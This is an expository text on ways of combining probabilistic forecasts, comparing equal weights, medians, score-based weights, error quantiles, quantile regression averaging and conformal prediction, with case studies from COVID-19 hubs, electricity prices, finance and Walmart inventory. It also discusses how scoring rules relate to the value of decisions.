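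Taylor and Taylor (2023), in *Combining Probabilistic Forecasts of COVID-19 Mortality in the United States*, extended the data to January 2021. They had forecasts from 49 teams for 52 series (the states, the District of Columbia and the national total) and tested the methods on the last 30 of 40 weeks. They now had enough history to try weights inversely proportional to each team's past loss, so a team with half the loss of another gets twice the weight. The table shows the quantile loss summed over 23 quantile levels and averaged over all series. States with many deaths dominate that average, so the last column gives the typical difference per series.

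| Method | Average loss | Typical difference from the simple average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simple average | 1,274 | |
| Median | 1,344 | 2.7% worse |
| Team with the best past record | 1,495 | 33.3% worse |
| Inverse-loss weights | 1,194 | 2.3% better |
| Inverse-loss weights with a tuning parameter | 1,115 | 2.0% better |

Using the forecast from the team with the best record was by far the worst of these choices. Taylor and Taylor also scored each team on the periods for which it had submitted forecasts, and even the best team did worse than the simple average. Weighting helped, but the gain for a typical series was small, and most of the gain in the average loss came from the national total. The tuning parameter, which controls how strongly the weights react to past losses, improved the national forecast but not the forecast for a typical state. For the states with the fewest deaths,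 no weighted method was significantly better than the simple average.

*Interval forecasts of weekly incident and cumulative COVID-19 mortality* (Taylor and Taylor, 2022) appeared in print earlier but used data up to January 2022, with more than 70 weeks of test forecasts. The median was ahead again. For cumulative deaths, its 95% intervals scored 65% better than those of the simple average, and its intervals at all levels together scored 43% better. For weekly new deaths, the median scored about 7% better over all levels, while the best method with inverse-score weights scored 12% better for the 95% intervals.

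Taylor and Taylor attribute the changing results to the number of outlying forecasts and the mix of models. The median copes better with outliers, but when they are rare it loses some accuracy because it discards information. Every method except the median gave better forecasts when limited to compartmental models, which track how people move between being susceptible, infected and recovered.

If forecasts arrive automatically from many sources and nobody checks them, an equally weighted median is the safer default. If someone screens the forecasts and the forecasters' ranking has been stable over a long period, modestly unequal weights based on past scores are worth trying. Neither set of studies supports relying only on the forecaster with the best past record.

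### Equal weights in England and across Europe

In England, a group of government and academic modellers combined their COVID-19 projections with a linear pool. *Combining models to generate consensus medium-term projections of hospital admissions* (Manley, Bayley and colleagues, 2024) evaluates the results between November 2021 and December 2022. Each model supplied quantiles from 5% to 95% for daily hospital admissions, occupied beds and deaths over the next four to six weeks. The group fitted a skewed normal distribution to each set of quantiles and averaged the densities with equal weights when at least three models were available.

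The projections assumed that nothing would change except the population's immunity, so the modellers didn't intend them as forecasts. But England lifted its last legal restrictions in February 2022, and Manley and colleagues consider the difference between the projections and forecasts minimal for most of this period.

No single model consistently beat the pool. Manley and colleagues calculated a relative WIS for admissions in each round of projections. The pool's median relative WIS was better than that of all but one model, and its worst result was better than any model's worst. Some model usually beat the pool in a given round, but not the same one each time. A planner who had to commit to one source for the whole year would have taken a real risk with any single model, and the pool helped mainly by avoiding very bad scores.

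The pool's intervals for admissions also had coverage closest to the stated 50% and 90%, except that one model was marginally better for 90% intervals less than four days ahead. The pool's intervals were among the widest. The models with the narrowest intervals had the worst coverage, so the linear pool's extra width helped, as expected when the components are overconfident. For deaths, the pool's 50% and 90% intervals both contained too many outcomes, but their coverage was still closer to the stated levels than any single model's.

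Pooling could not remove errors that the models shared. All of them tended to project too many admissions, especially near the peaks of waves, and so did the pool. Its forecasts were worst around turning points. None of the models anticipated that the waves would recur roughly every ten weeks, so no choice of weights could have produced a pool that did. Manley and colleagues didn't compare equal weights with other weights. They note that any weighted scheme would have had to adapt as models joined and left the group.

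The European hub, which took the median of its models' quantiles, had a similar record. *Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations* reports that its ensemble forecasts of deaths one to four weeks ahead beat at least three quarters of the models in 30 of 32 countries and every model in 8. Its case forecasts beat at least three quarters of the models in 22 countries and every model in 3. The case forecasts were well calibrated one week ahead but became increasingly overconfident at longer horizons, while the 95% intervals for deaths stayed well calibrated up to four weeks ahead.

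## Building a distribution around a combined point forecast

A combination's past errors show how wide its distribution should be. In the European hub's record, for example, the case forecasts were too narrow at longer horizons. A planner with such a record can average the point forecasts and build a distribution from the average's past errors, without combining distributions.

Suppose the shop uses Bates and Granger's weights, and A's and B's errors are unbiased, independent, normal and as large as stated. A long record will then show that the combined forecast's errors are normal with a standard deviation of about 4.5. This week's combined forecast is 116, so the shop orders the 0.9 quantile, about 122 units. The expected CRPS is 2.52, better than the linear pool's 2.71 with its best weights. If both methods use equal weights, their scores are nearly the same (3.15 for the combined forecast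 and 3.19 for the pool).

The errors of the average also reflect the correlation between the forecasters' errors, which an individual forecaster's distribution can't include. If A and B both had errors with a standard deviation of 10 and a correlation of 0.5, the errors of their simple average would have a standard deviation of 8.7. The shop would find that number in its records whatever standard deviations A and B had claimed, and even if they had given only point forecasts. A formula for the variance would be less reliable. *Investigating improvements in the accuracy of prediction intervals for combinations of forecasts* (1999) points out that theoretical variances for combined forecasts are hard to derive, because combining doesn't identify the process that generates the data.

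### Quantiles of past errors

The simplest method only requires sorting past forecast errors. For each past week, the shop subtracts the combined forecast it issued from actual demand. To get the 0.9 quantile for next week, it adds the 0.9 quantile of these errors to the new combined forecast. Repeating this at every probability level gives a full distribution. The method turns a safety margin into an explicit forecast. It also corrects bias, because a combination that usually forecasts too low has mostly positive errors, which shift the distribution upward.

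The errors must come from forecasts that the combination made before the outcome was known. If the shop chooses the weights on the same weeks it uses to measure the errors, the errors will be too small.

With 50 weeks of records and the standard deviation of 4.5, the estimated 0.9 quantile has a standard error of about 1.1 units, which is accurate enough for the shop. Extreme quantiles are much harder to estimate. Only one error in a hundred should exceed the 0.99 quantile, so 50 errors provide almost no information about it.

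Errors also grow with the forecast horizon, so the forecaster needs a separate distribution for each horizon and may have very few errors for some of them. Krüger and Plett (2022), in *Prediction intervals for economic fixed-event forecasts*, faced this problem with forecasts of annual GDP growth in Germany. Ten institutions had made 1,307 forecasts for the years 1991 to 2022, at 525 different horizons of up to two years. That is about 2.5 errors per horizon. Krüger and Plett therefore estimated all the horizons together, on the assumption that uncertainty grows with the horizon and then levels off. In their simplest version the errors are normal, and their standard deviation at a horizon of $h$ weeks is

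$$\sigma_h=\frac{\theta_1}{1+\exp\left(-\frac{h-\theta_2}{\theta_3}\right)}.$$

Here $\theta_1$ is the standard deviation at very long horizons, $\theta_2$ is the horizon at which the standard deviation is half of $\theta_1$, and $\theta_3$ controls how gradually it changes with the horizon. If a forecaster predicts in mid-September that growth will be 2.1% this year and 1.7% next year, the German results suggest 80% intervals of roughly 1.75% to 2.45% for this year and −0.3% to 3.7% for next year. The second interval is more than five times as wide, a difference that the point forecasts alone don't show.

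Krüger and Plett also compared the approach with the pooled probability forecasts of respondents to the US Survey of Professional Forecasters. Intervals built from past errors of the survey's point forecasts clearly beat those from the pooled forecasts. This is direct evidence for combining point forecasts first, but the test was not in real time. To forecast each year, they estimated the error distribution from all the other years, including later ones.

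In their simulations, a longer record helped more than additional errors from the same years. With 500 errors from 30 years, the normal version's interval score was 5.71, against 5.58 for the true distribution. Doubling the number of errors from the same 30 years improved the score to 5.68, while spreading 500 errors over 60 years improved it to 5.65. Forecasts for the same year tend to miss in the same direction, so extra forecasts for that year add little information.

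The German intervals describe the error of one institution's forecast. A planner who uses the average of the ten institutions' forecasts should instead measure the errors of that average, which will usually be smaller.

### Quantile regression averaging

Adding error quantiles to a combined forecast gives a distribution with the same width every week. Quantile regression averaging, which Nowotarski and Weron proposed for electricity prices, lets the width depend on the point forecasts. For each probability level $\alpha$, the forecaster fits a separate regression with the point forecasts $x_A$ and $x_B$ as the regressors:

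$$q_\alpha=b_{0,\alpha}+b_{A,\alpha}\,x_A+b_{B,\alpha}\,x_B.$$

The coefficients minimise the total quantile loss at level $\alpha$ over the past record. If the shop fixed the slopes at 0.2 and 0.8 for every level, the best intercept would be the $\alpha$ quantile of the combination's past errors, so the error-quantile method is a special case of this one.

Suppose the shop's regressions give

$$q_{0.1}=-4+0.15x_A+0.83x_B,\qquad q_{0.9}=-2+0.25x_A+0.82x_B.$$

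With this week's forecasts of 100 and 120, the 80% interval runs from 110.6 to 121.4. If both forecasts were 50% higher, it would run from 167.9 to 183.1, which is 4.4 units wider. The interval widens because busy weeks were less predictable in the data used to fit the regressions. But the regressions are linear, so they can't widen the interval whenever A and B disagree, regardless of which is higher. To do that, the shop would have to add the absolute difference between the forecasts as another regressor.

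The separate regressions can also produce a 0.8 quantile above the 0.9 quantile. The usual remedy is to sort the quantiles into ascending order. The number of coefficients is a more serious problem. With two forecasters and eleven quantile levels, the shop has to estimate 33 coefficients, and in a record of 50 weeks only two or three outcomes lie above the 0.95 quantile. People who combine many forecasts often add a penalty that shrinks the coefficients.

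The method has a strong record in energy forecasting. The top two teams in the electricity price track of the 2014 Global Energy Forecasting Competition used versions of it. But its intervals were often too narrow in the studies that Agrawal and O'Sullivan (2026) review in *Tail reliability in probabilistic electricity price forecasts*. For example, its 90% intervals contained only 80.9% of outcomes in Kath and Ziel's study of Nordic prices in 2013.

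### Conformal prediction

Kath and Ziel's alternative was conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed. It also uses past errors, but has a coverage guarantee. To make a 90% interval from $n$ past errors, the shop ignores their signs and finds the $k$th smallest, where $k$ is $0.9(n+1)$ rounded up. The interval is the combined forecast plus or minus that error.

The guarantee assumes that the past errors and the next one are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The next error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to $n+1$ among all $n+1$ errors. The chance that it is no larger than the $k$th smallest past error is therefore at least $k/(n+1)$, which is at least 90%. With 50 weeks, $k$ is 46 and the coverage is at least 46/51, or 90.2%. The errors don't have to be normal and the combined forecast doesn't have to be good, though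 a bad forecast will give wide intervals.

To choose its order, the shop can add the 46th smallest of its 50 signed errors to 116, which gives a quantity that covers demand in at least 90% of weeks. For a point forecast, conformal prediction is thus the error-quantile method with a small correction for the length of the record. Because of this correction, a 99% interval needs at least 99 past errors, and with only 50 the interval is infinitely wide.

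Exchangeability is a strong assumption for data that arrive in order. It fails if the errors grow as the shop grows, or if a surprise in one week tends to carry over into the next. Forecasters often recalculate the correction from a recent window of errors, which helps when conditions drift but weakens the guarantee.

Even when the guarantee holds, it applies to coverage averaged over all weeks, not to coverage within each kind of week. Suppose the combination's errors have a standard deviation of 3 in nine weeks out of ten and 12 in the tenth, when the town holds a market. An interval of ±6.1 contains 90% of outcomes overall, but 96% in ordinary weeks and only 39% in market weeks. The problem has little effect on the average CRPS, which is 2.33 if the shop uses the same error distribution every week and 2.20 if it uses the right one for each kind of week.

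If the shop knows when the market is on, it can divide each past error by the typical error size for that kind of week. It then finds the quantiles of these scaled errors and multiplies them by the error size expected next week. The 90% interval becomes ±4.9 in ordinary weeks and ±19.7 in market weeks. Kath and Ziel scaled their errors in a similar way. Their 90% intervals contained 89.5% to 90.3% of outcomes but were wider than those from quantile regression averaging.

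### A year of British electricity prices

Agrawal and O'Sullivan compared conformal prediction with forecast combination on the hourly prices of Great Britain's day-ahead electricity auction. Every forecast used only information available at 09:20 on the day before delivery, and the test covered all 8,759 hours of 2025. Three models supplied the components:

- A standard autoregressive model produced three point forecasts, each from a different length of past data, and quantile regression averaging turned them into a distribution.
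- A quantile regression forest, which is a large set of decision trees, built its distribution from past prices in similar conditions.
- A recurrent neural network learned each quantile directly.

They then applied a conformal correction to the network's intervals, using its errors over the latest 60 days. Separately, they combined the three models with a version of quantile regression averaging that uses quantiles as regressors instead of point forecasts. For example, the combined 0.95 quantile comes from a regression on the three models' 0.95 quantiles. The table gives results for 90% intervals, with widths and scores in pounds per megawatt-hour.

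| Forecast | CRPS | Coverage | Average width | Interval score | Coverage when the price exceeded £200 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Point forecasts, then quantile regression | 6.52 | 89.3% | 37.4 | 71.2 | 6% |
| Forest | 5.85 | 91.7% | 36.6 | 47.8 | 71% |
| Neural network | 5.59 | 89.5% | 32.5 | 51.2 | 12% |
| Neural network with conformal correction | – | 90.0% | 34.1 | 51.7 | 19% |
| Combination of all three | 5.14 | 90.0% | 32.8 | 44.1 | 65% |

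The conformal correction brought coverage to exactly the intended 90%. But it moved the upper bound by the same amount in every hour of a day, so it couldn't widen the interval more for the hours when a spike was most likely, and the interval score got slightly worse. The combination could adjust hour by hour. Its regressions gave the forest more weight in the tails and the network more in the centre, and it covered far more of the spikes with intervals almost as narrow as the network's.

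The last column needs care because it selects hours by their outcome. Only 52 hours had prices above £200, and even an ideal forecast would miss many of them, since a 90% interval is meant to exclude the 5% of prices that are most surprisingly high. The quantile loss at the 0.95 level is a fairer test, and the combination did best on it, with 1.15 against 1.22 for the forest, 1.39 for the network and 1.70 for the quantile regression on point forecasts.

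The poor result in the first row is weak evidence against combining point forecasts first. The autoregressive model had no gas prices or outage reports, and its three point forecasts came from the same method, so combining them could add little. Quantile regression on the forest's and the network's point forecasts would have been a cleaner test, but Agrawal and O'Sullivan didn't try it. In German and Spanish markets, Lipiecki, Uniejewski and Weron got the opposite result in 2024. They turned point forecasts into distributions with a mixture of quantile regression averaging, conformal prediction and a third method, and the mixture beat a neural network that forecasts the distribution directly.

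The test year also shows how exchangeability fails. The network's 80% intervals contained 77.8% of outcomes. A fixed conformal correction based on errors from the second half of 2024 raised coverage too far, to 84.8%, while the 60-day version gave 80.1%.

### Financial risk and oil prices

An error distribution that is the same every day is at a disadvantage in stock markets, which alternate between calm and turbulent periods. Banks have long used such a distribution in a method called historical simulation. They estimate a portfolio's Value-at-Risk, the loss it will exceed on 2.5% of days, by taking the corresponding quantile of, say, the last 250 daily returns. Daily returns average close to zero, so this is nearly the same as putting past errors around a constant point forecast.

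Taylor and Wang (2025), in *Combining a Large Pool of Forecasts of Value-at-Risk and Expected Shortfall*, used it as the benchmark for 19 ways of combining forecasts. They forecast Value-at-Risk and expected shortfall (the average return on the worst 2.5% of days) for six stock indices over 1,800 days. Their 90 component methods ranged from historical simulation to models of changing volatility. The table shows the percentage improvement over the benchmark, averaged over the indices and five scoring rules. The column headings give the number of methods in the pool and the number of past days used to fit the models and the combinations.

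| Combination | 90 methods, 1,800 days | 6 methods, 1,800 days | 90 methods, 900 days | 6 methods, 900 days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Method with the best recent score | 13.5 | 14.5 | 14.9 | 17.1 |
| Simple average of the forecasts | 14.1 | 13.6 | 15.0 | 15.2 |
| Average of probabilities | 14.4 | 13.8 | 16.0 | 15.4 |
| Weights based on past scores | 14.4 | 14.7 | 15.7 | 17.4 |

Every combination beat historical simulation by a wide margin, because most of the component methods track volatility. Taylor and Wang averaged probabilities by inferring a full distribution from each method's pair of forecasts and combining the distributions in a linear pool. The pool's forecasts were more extreme than the simple average's. This helped with 90 methods, because the simple average understated the risk, but made little difference with six. Weights based on past scores did best with six methods,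 although Taylor and Wang had picked those six partly for their expected accuracy.

The shorter record gave better results for every combination. Recent data describe the current market better, and this outweighs the extra precision from older data. The choice is harder for someone who relies on a combination's past errors, because estimating the tails takes many observations and the older ones may no longer apply. Filtered historical simulation, one of the component methods, is a compromise. It divides each past return by the volatility a model forecast for that day, then rescales the result to today's volatility, as the shop did for market weeks.

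The centre of a distribution may carry none of the information that matters to a planner, as oil prices show. *Forecasting Oil Prices Across the Distribution* (Bjørnland, Hardy and Korobilis, 2026) forecasts monthly prices up to a year ahead, using a separate set of equations for each quantile. When the model included a measure of economic uncertainty, its quantile loss at the 0.1 level between 2008 and 2025 was 13% to 24% lower than that of a no-change forecast. At the median, the gain was at most 8% and disappeared at horizons of six months or more. An analyst who combined point forecasts would have seen little reason to use the uncertainty measure, and could not have told from an average of past errors that a price collapse was more likely in a particular month.

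The model was much worse at the 0.9 level than a rival with changing volatility, so Bjørnland and colleagues combined the two models' quantiles level by level. With a measure of financial uncertainty as the predictor and equal weights, the combination's average quantile loss was 10% lower than the rival's at the 0.1 level, 1% lower at the median and 3% lower at the 0.9 level. Re-estimating the weights each month to minimise the loss over the previous 75 months increased the gain at the 0.1 level to 17% but reduced it at the 0.9 level to 1%. With the broader measure of economic uncertainty as the predictor, the combination's loss at the 0.9 level was 5% higher than the rival's with monthly re-estimated weights and 1% higher with equal weights.

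### Intervals in the M4 competition

The M4 forecasting competition of 2018 covered 100,000 time series and asked for point forecasts and 95% prediction intervals. Of its 17 most accurate methods, 12 were combinations (*The M4 Competition*). Some teams used different methods to combine their point forecasts and their intervals. Montero-Manso and colleagues, who came second, used machine learning to choose weights for the point forecasts but a simple average of three basic methods' bounds for the intervals (*The uncertainty estimation of feature-based forecast combinations*, 2019). Petropoulos and Svetunkov used the median of four standard models for both, and came sixth on both (*A Simple Combination of Univariate Models*, 2020).

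In 2020, Grushka-Cockayne and Jose combined the 20 valid sets of intervals from the competition. Most teams had misjudged their uncertainty. Averaging the bounds improved both calibration and accuracy. The median and interior trimming, which drops the innermost bounds, were the most robust methods across the 100,000 series. These methods don't need past errors, which is especially useful when many series are short.

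Choosing which methods to combine seems to matter much more for intervals than for point forecasts. In *Another look at forecast trimming for combinations* (2022), the best rule for trimming the pool before averaging it with equal weights reduced point forecast errors by 1% to 3% and the interval score by 41%. The untrimmed pool had the best coverage, but only because its intervals were much wider. Trimming only to remove erratic methods improved the point forecasts but not the intervals. The best rule was also based on the methods' accuracy and how much they differed from one another.

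### Which to combine first

Combining the point forecasts first is the better choice when the planner has a long record of errors from the same combination and the size of those errors is stable or depends on something observable, such as the season. It is often the only choice, because many forecasters publish only point forecasts. It is also safer when no one has checked whether the forecasters' published distributions are calibrated. With a few dozen errors, the planner should use error quantiles or conformal prediction, and wait for a few hundred before using quantile regression.

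A planner should combine the distributions when the forecasters know something about this week's uncertainty that past errors don't reflect. A's and B's distributions might widen before a storm, or split into two peaks if a rival shop may reopen. The planner also has to start from the distributions when there is no relevant record of past errors, as with new products or projections for policies that a government may never adopt. The same is true when the forecasters keep changing, as in England's group of epidemic modellers, because last year's errors came from a different combination.

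A planner who has both a long record and informative distributions can use the record to set the weights at each quantile, as Agrawal and O'Sullivan did, or to recalibrate a pooled density. A simpler option is to keep the combined point forecast and divide each of its past errors by the average standard deviation the forecasters stated that week, then multiply the results by this week's average. The stated widths then only have to be right relative to one another. If A and B always state standard deviations half as large as they should be, the scaled errors will be twice as large, and the final distribution will still have the right width.

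## Whether a better score means a better plan

The shop can combine A's and B's forecasts into one distribution in several ways, and it can score each method on past weeks. But the shop makes money by ordering well, and the method with the best score doesn't always lead to the best order.

### Quality and value

In 1993 the meteorologist Allan Murphy distinguished three ways a forecast can be good. As Brooks and Doswell (1996) summarise them, consistency is how well a forecast matches the forecaster's own best judgment, quality is how well forecasts match what happens, and value is what users gain or lose from having the forecasts. Proper scores reward consistency and measure quality, but value also depends on the user. Palmer and Richardson quote Murphy's remark that "forecasts possess no intrinsic value" and acquire it by influencing decisions.

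Murphy added that a forecast's value doesn't rise in proportion to its quality, and can even fall while one measure of quality improves. Suppose demand exceeds 110 in 20% of weeks, and the shop can subscribe to one of two services that warn of these busy weeks. One service warns often and the other rarely. After a warning, the shop can book a second van, which avoids a loss of 300 if the week is busy.

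*Predictability and economic value*, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, gives a formula for what such warnings are worth. Let $o$ be how often the event happens, $H$ the share of events that get a warning, $F$ the share of non-events that get a false alarm, and $\alpha$ the user's cost-loss ratio. The value is

$$V=\frac{\min(\alpha,o)-F\alpha(1-o)+Ho(1-\alpha)-o}{\min(\alpha,o)-o\alpha},$$

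where 0 is the value of knowing only the long-run frequency and 1 is the value of a perfect forecast.

| | Frequent warnings | Rare warnings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Busy weeks with a warning | 90% | 60% |
| Other weeks with a warning | 30% | 5% |
| Weeks with a correct forecast | 74% | 88% |
| Value if the van costs 30 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Value if the van costs 150 | −0.30 | 0.40 |

The service with rare warnings is correct more often, but the service with frequent warnings is worth far more if the van is cheap. If the van is expensive, the shop would do better to ignore the frequent warnings. No single quality score can rank the two services correctly for both kinds of user.

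The same thing happens with density forecasts. Suppose demand is normal with mean 120 and standard deviation 5. An overconfident forecaster has the right mean but states a standard deviation of 2, and a biased forecaster has the right standard deviation but a mean of 124. The overconfident forecaster has the better expected CRPS, 3.2 against 3.7. But a shop that loses 9 for each unit it is short and 1 for each unit left over has a critical ratio of 0.9, so its best order is 126.4 units. It would order 122.6 under the overconfident forecast and 130.4 under the biased one, with expected costs of 12.3 and 10.7. If both costs were 5 per unit, the overconfident forecast would have the lower expected cost, 19.9 against 26.0.

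The CRPS averages over all critical ratios, so a forecast can score better on average and still be worse at a particular shop's ratio.

### Deriving a score from a decision

A user who knows their decision can build a score from it. Gerding, Reich and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts with allocation scoring rules*, set out a general recipe:

1. State the loss $s(x,y)$ from taking action $x$ when the outcome is $y$.
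2. For a forecast $F$, find the action $x^F$ with the lowest expected loss if $F$ is right.
3. When the outcome is known, record the loss from that action, $S(F,y)=s(x^F,y)$.

The shop's best action under each forecast is to order the 0.9 quantile, and the score is the cost of the resulting surplus or shortage. If demand is 125, ordering from B's forecast leaves 1.4 units unsold and scores 1.4. Ordering from A's forecast leaves the shop 12.2 units short and scores about 110.

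Any score built this way is proper. A forecaster who believes $F$ could instead report some other distribution $G$, and the user would then take the action $x^G$. But $x^F$ has the lowest expected loss under $F$ by definition, so

$$\mathbb{E}_F[s(x^G,Y)]-\mathbb{E}_F[s(x^F,Y)]\ge 0.$$

The forecaster can't expect to gain by misreporting. The inequality also holds for any loss function if $F$ is the true distribution of the outcome. A forecast that matches the whole distribution is therefore best for every user, and users rank forecasts differently only because real forecasts are wrong in different ways.

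However, these scores are usually not strictly proper. Two forecasts with the same 0.9 quantile lead the shop to place the same order, so they get the same score even if one of them is absurd everywhere else. Similarly, a user deciding whether to book a van at a cost-loss ratio of 0.2 will book it whether the forecast chance of a busy week is 21% or 98%, so both forecasts get the same score.

*Aligning the Evaluation of Probabilistic Predictions with Downstream Value* (2025) notes that carrying out the user's task for every forecast, as the recipe requires, often takes a lot of time and money, and that the resulting loss doesn't show how to improve the forecast. The shop can calculate its loss in a moment, but an electricity company may have to solve a large scheduling problem for each forecast.

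### Sharing out a fixed supply

Gerding and colleagues applied the recipe to a health agency that must divide a limited supply, such as ventilators, among several regions before it knows how many each will need. The agency has $K$ units and gives $x_i$ to region $i$, whose need is $Y_i$ with forecast CDF $F_i$. The loss is the total unmet need, so the agency minimises

$$\sum_i\mathbb{E}[\max(Y_i-x_i,0)]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_i x_i=K.$$

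Taking one unit from region 1 raises its expected unmet need by the probability that it would have used that unit, which is $1-F_1(x_1)$. Giving the unit to region 2 lowers the expected unmet need there by $1-F_2(x_2)$. If these probabilities differ, the agency can lower total expected unmet need by moving units to the region with the higher probability. So at the best split, every region has the same probability $\tau$ of receiving enough, and its share is its $\tau$ quantile. The agency finds $\tau$ by raising it until the quantiles add up to $K$.

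This resembles the newsvendor rule, except that the size of the supply determines the probability level instead of the costs.

The allocation score is the unmet need that results from this split, minus the unmet need that would have remained even with perfect foresight:

$$\sum_i\max(y_i-x_i,0)-\max\Big(\sum_i y_i-K,\,0\Big).$$

The best possible score is 0. Suppose the forecasts for two regions are exponential distributions with means 1 and 4. The $\tau$ quantile of an exponential distribution with mean $\sigma$ is $-\sigma\ln(1-\tau)$, so the best shares are always proportional to the means. With 5 units, the regions get 1 and 4, and each has a 63% chance of receiving enough. With 10 units, they get 2 and 8, and each has an 86% chance.

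Suppose the needs turn out to be 1 and 10. With 5 units to allocate, the second region falls 6 short. The total need is 11, so any split would have left at least 6 units unmet, and the forecast scores 0. With 10 units, the second region falls 2 short and the first gets 1 more than it needs. Perfect foresight would have left only 1 unit unmet, so the forecast scores 1.

A forecaster who doubled both means, to 2 and 8, would recommend the same splits and get the same scores. But the CRPS, summed over the regions, is 4.9 for the original forecast and 3.0 for the doubled one, which is closer to the large need in the second region. The agency gains nothing from that improvement, because its supply is fixed and it only needs to know how the regions compare.

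### Hospital admissions in the Omicron wave

Gerding and colleagues tested the score on forecasts from the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub of new hospital admissions 14 days ahead in all 50 states and Washington DC. The forecasts came from 15 Mondays between November 2021 and February 2022, which covered the first Omicron wave. The hypothetical supply was 15,000 units a day, less than the national need at the peak and more than enough before and after it. They also scored a split in proportion to each state's population, which needs no forecast.

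The table shows the results for 3 January 2022, near the national peak, and the averages over 13 weeks for the nine models that submitted forecasts every week. Lower is better for both scores.

| Forecast | Allocation score, 3 January | WIS, 3 January | Allocation score, 13 weeks | WIS, 13 weeks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CU-select | 669 | 133 | 502 | 81 |
| Hub ensemble | 873 | 159 | 389 | 70 |
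| USC-SI_kJalpha | 995 | 91 | 1,473 | 155 |
| JHUAPL-Gecko | 1,034 | 164 | 929 | 110 |
| MUNI-ARIMA | 1,084 | 169 | 707 | 116 |
| Hub trained ensemble | 1,089 | 169 | 483 | 87 |
| Hub baseline | 1,175 | 170 | 594 | 93 |
| JHUAPL-Bucky | 1,358 | 102 | 643 | 112 |
| JHUAPL-SLPHospEns | 1,540 | 129 | 526 | 67 |
| UVA-Ensemble | 2,469 | 213 | – | – |
| Split by population | 865 | – | 464 | – |

On 3 January, the rank correlation between WIS and the allocation score was only 0.33, where 1 would mean identical rankings. JHUAPL-Bucky had the second-best WIS and the third-worst allocation score. CU-select forecast too few admissions, so it had a mediocre WIS, but it was roughly right about how the states compared. JHUAPL-Bucky's distributions were closer to the outcomes in many states, but allocations based on it would have sent too much to states such as Pennsylvania and Michigan and too little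 to Florida and California.

Over 13 weeks, the rankings agreed much more closely, with a rank correlation of 0.83. The same four models ranked highest on both scores, although the model with the best WIS, JHUAPL-SLPHospEns, ranked fourth on the allocation score. An agency that chose a model by its long-run WIS would have avoided the worst models but not found the best one for its purpose.

The Hub's ensemble had the best average allocation score and the second-best WIS, so combining forecasts helped on both measures. It was also the only forecast that beat the split by population over the 13 weeks, and it did so by 16%. A health agency could reasonably ask why it should use any of the individual models for this decision, since dividing the supply by population would have worked better. The agency couldn't learn this from the WIS, because a split by population isn't a forecast.

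The size of the differences depends on the assumed supply. Allocation scores are largest when the total need is close to the supply, because almost any split uses every unit when there is far too little and meets every need when there is plenty. The 13-week averages therefore depend heavily on a few Mondays when national admissions were near 15,000. Gerding and colleagues also averaged the 3 January scores over supplies from 200 to 60,000. The model with the best WIS, USC-SI_kJalpha, ranked third of ten on the allocation score at 15,000 but seventh on this average.

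The score also counts every unmet need equally and doesn't account for fairness between states. It doesn't suit vaccines or other measures that change how many people fall ill, because it assumes that the split has no effect on the need.

The teams also didn't know about this score when they made their forecasts. They submitted 23 quantiles for each state, and Gerding and colleagues had to fill in the rest of each distribution. They show that this makes the test improper. For example, they gave every forecast normal tails, so a forecaster who believed in heavier tails could be judged on a split the forecaster would not have recommended. They suggest that a hub could announce the score in advance or ask teams to submit their recommended splits.

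### Orders for products in Walmart stores

The allocation study scored existing forecasts and combinations, but a forecaster can also choose a combination's weights to suit a decision. *Multi-objective probabilistic forecast combination for inventory demand* (Wang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) does this for daily sales of individual products in ten Walmart stores.

They combined four forecasts in a linear pool. Two resample past sales, and the others use a Poisson and a negative binomial distribution whose mean changes over time. They chose the weights on 56 days of data and tested the pools on the next 28 days. Each product in each store had its own series, and about 60% of the daily sales figures were zero. They excluded 1,587 series that had no sales in the 56 days but some in the 28, leaving 28,903.

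Each unit left over cost 1, and each unit short cost 4, 9 or 19. The order was the quantile at the corresponding critical ratio of 0.8, 0.9 or 0.95. The ranked probability score, a version of the CRPS for whole numbers, measured the accuracy of the whole distribution. The table gives results for the lowest and highest shortage costs.

| Forecast | Score, shortage cost 4 | Ordering cost, shortage cost 4 | Score, shortage cost 19 | Ordering cost, shortage cost 19 |
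| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poisson model alone | 1.13 | 64.6 | 1.13 | 129.1 |
| Pool, equal weights | 1.19 | 65.6 | 1.19 | 124.5 |
| Pool, weights minimising the score | 1.16 | 65.5 | 1.16 | 124.9 |
| Pool, weights minimising the cost | 1.20 | 65.2 | 1.75 | 121.6 |
| Pool, weights balancing score and cost | 1.14 | 65.4 | 1.14 | 122.3 |

The Poisson model had the best score of the four individual forecasts. When a shortage cost 4, its orders also cost less than those from any other forecast, including the pools, so the better score did mean a better plan. When a shortage cost 19, every pool in the table led to lower costs. The Poisson model's orders fell short by about twice as many units as the equally weighted pool's. A Poisson distribution has a variance equal to its mean, so the model probably gave too little weight to days of unusually high sales. Such an error hardly affects a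 score that covers the whole distribution, but it matters a lot to a shop that orders the 0.95 quantile.

At the higher shortage cost, weights chosen to minimise cost saved 2.6% compared with weights chosen to minimise the score. The savings were 1.7% at a shortage cost of 9 and 0.5% at 4. A retailer of Walmart's size might well care about 2.6%, but equal weights were already slightly cheaper than the score-minimising weights.

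The cost-minimising pool saved money, but its distribution was much worse. Its ranked probability score was 1.75, worse than the four individual forecasts' scores of 1.13 to 1.34. Its weights only needed to produce a good 0.95 quantile. Because orders are whole numbers, many sets of weights give the same orders and the same cost, and minimising cost alone does not favour the set with the best distribution.

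Wang and colleagues' own method looks for weights that do well on both measures. A computer search finds pools where improving either the score or the cost would worsen the other, then picks the one closest to the best values of both. At a shortage cost of 19, this pool cost only 0.5% more than the cost-minimising pool and scored 35% better. It even scored slightly better than the pool whose weights were chosen to minimise the score, which suggests that those weights had fitted some of the noise in the 56 days.

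Wang and colleagues also tested what happens if the shop misjudges its shortage cost. They kept the orders chosen for a shortage cost of 19 and recalculated the total cost for true shortage costs up to 20% lower or higher. The rankings changed little, and they conclude that the method is robust to moderate mistakes. But the cost-minimising pool's saving over the equally weighted one fell from 5.1 when the true shortage cost was 20% lower to 2.9 when the shop was right and 0.8 when it was 20% higher.

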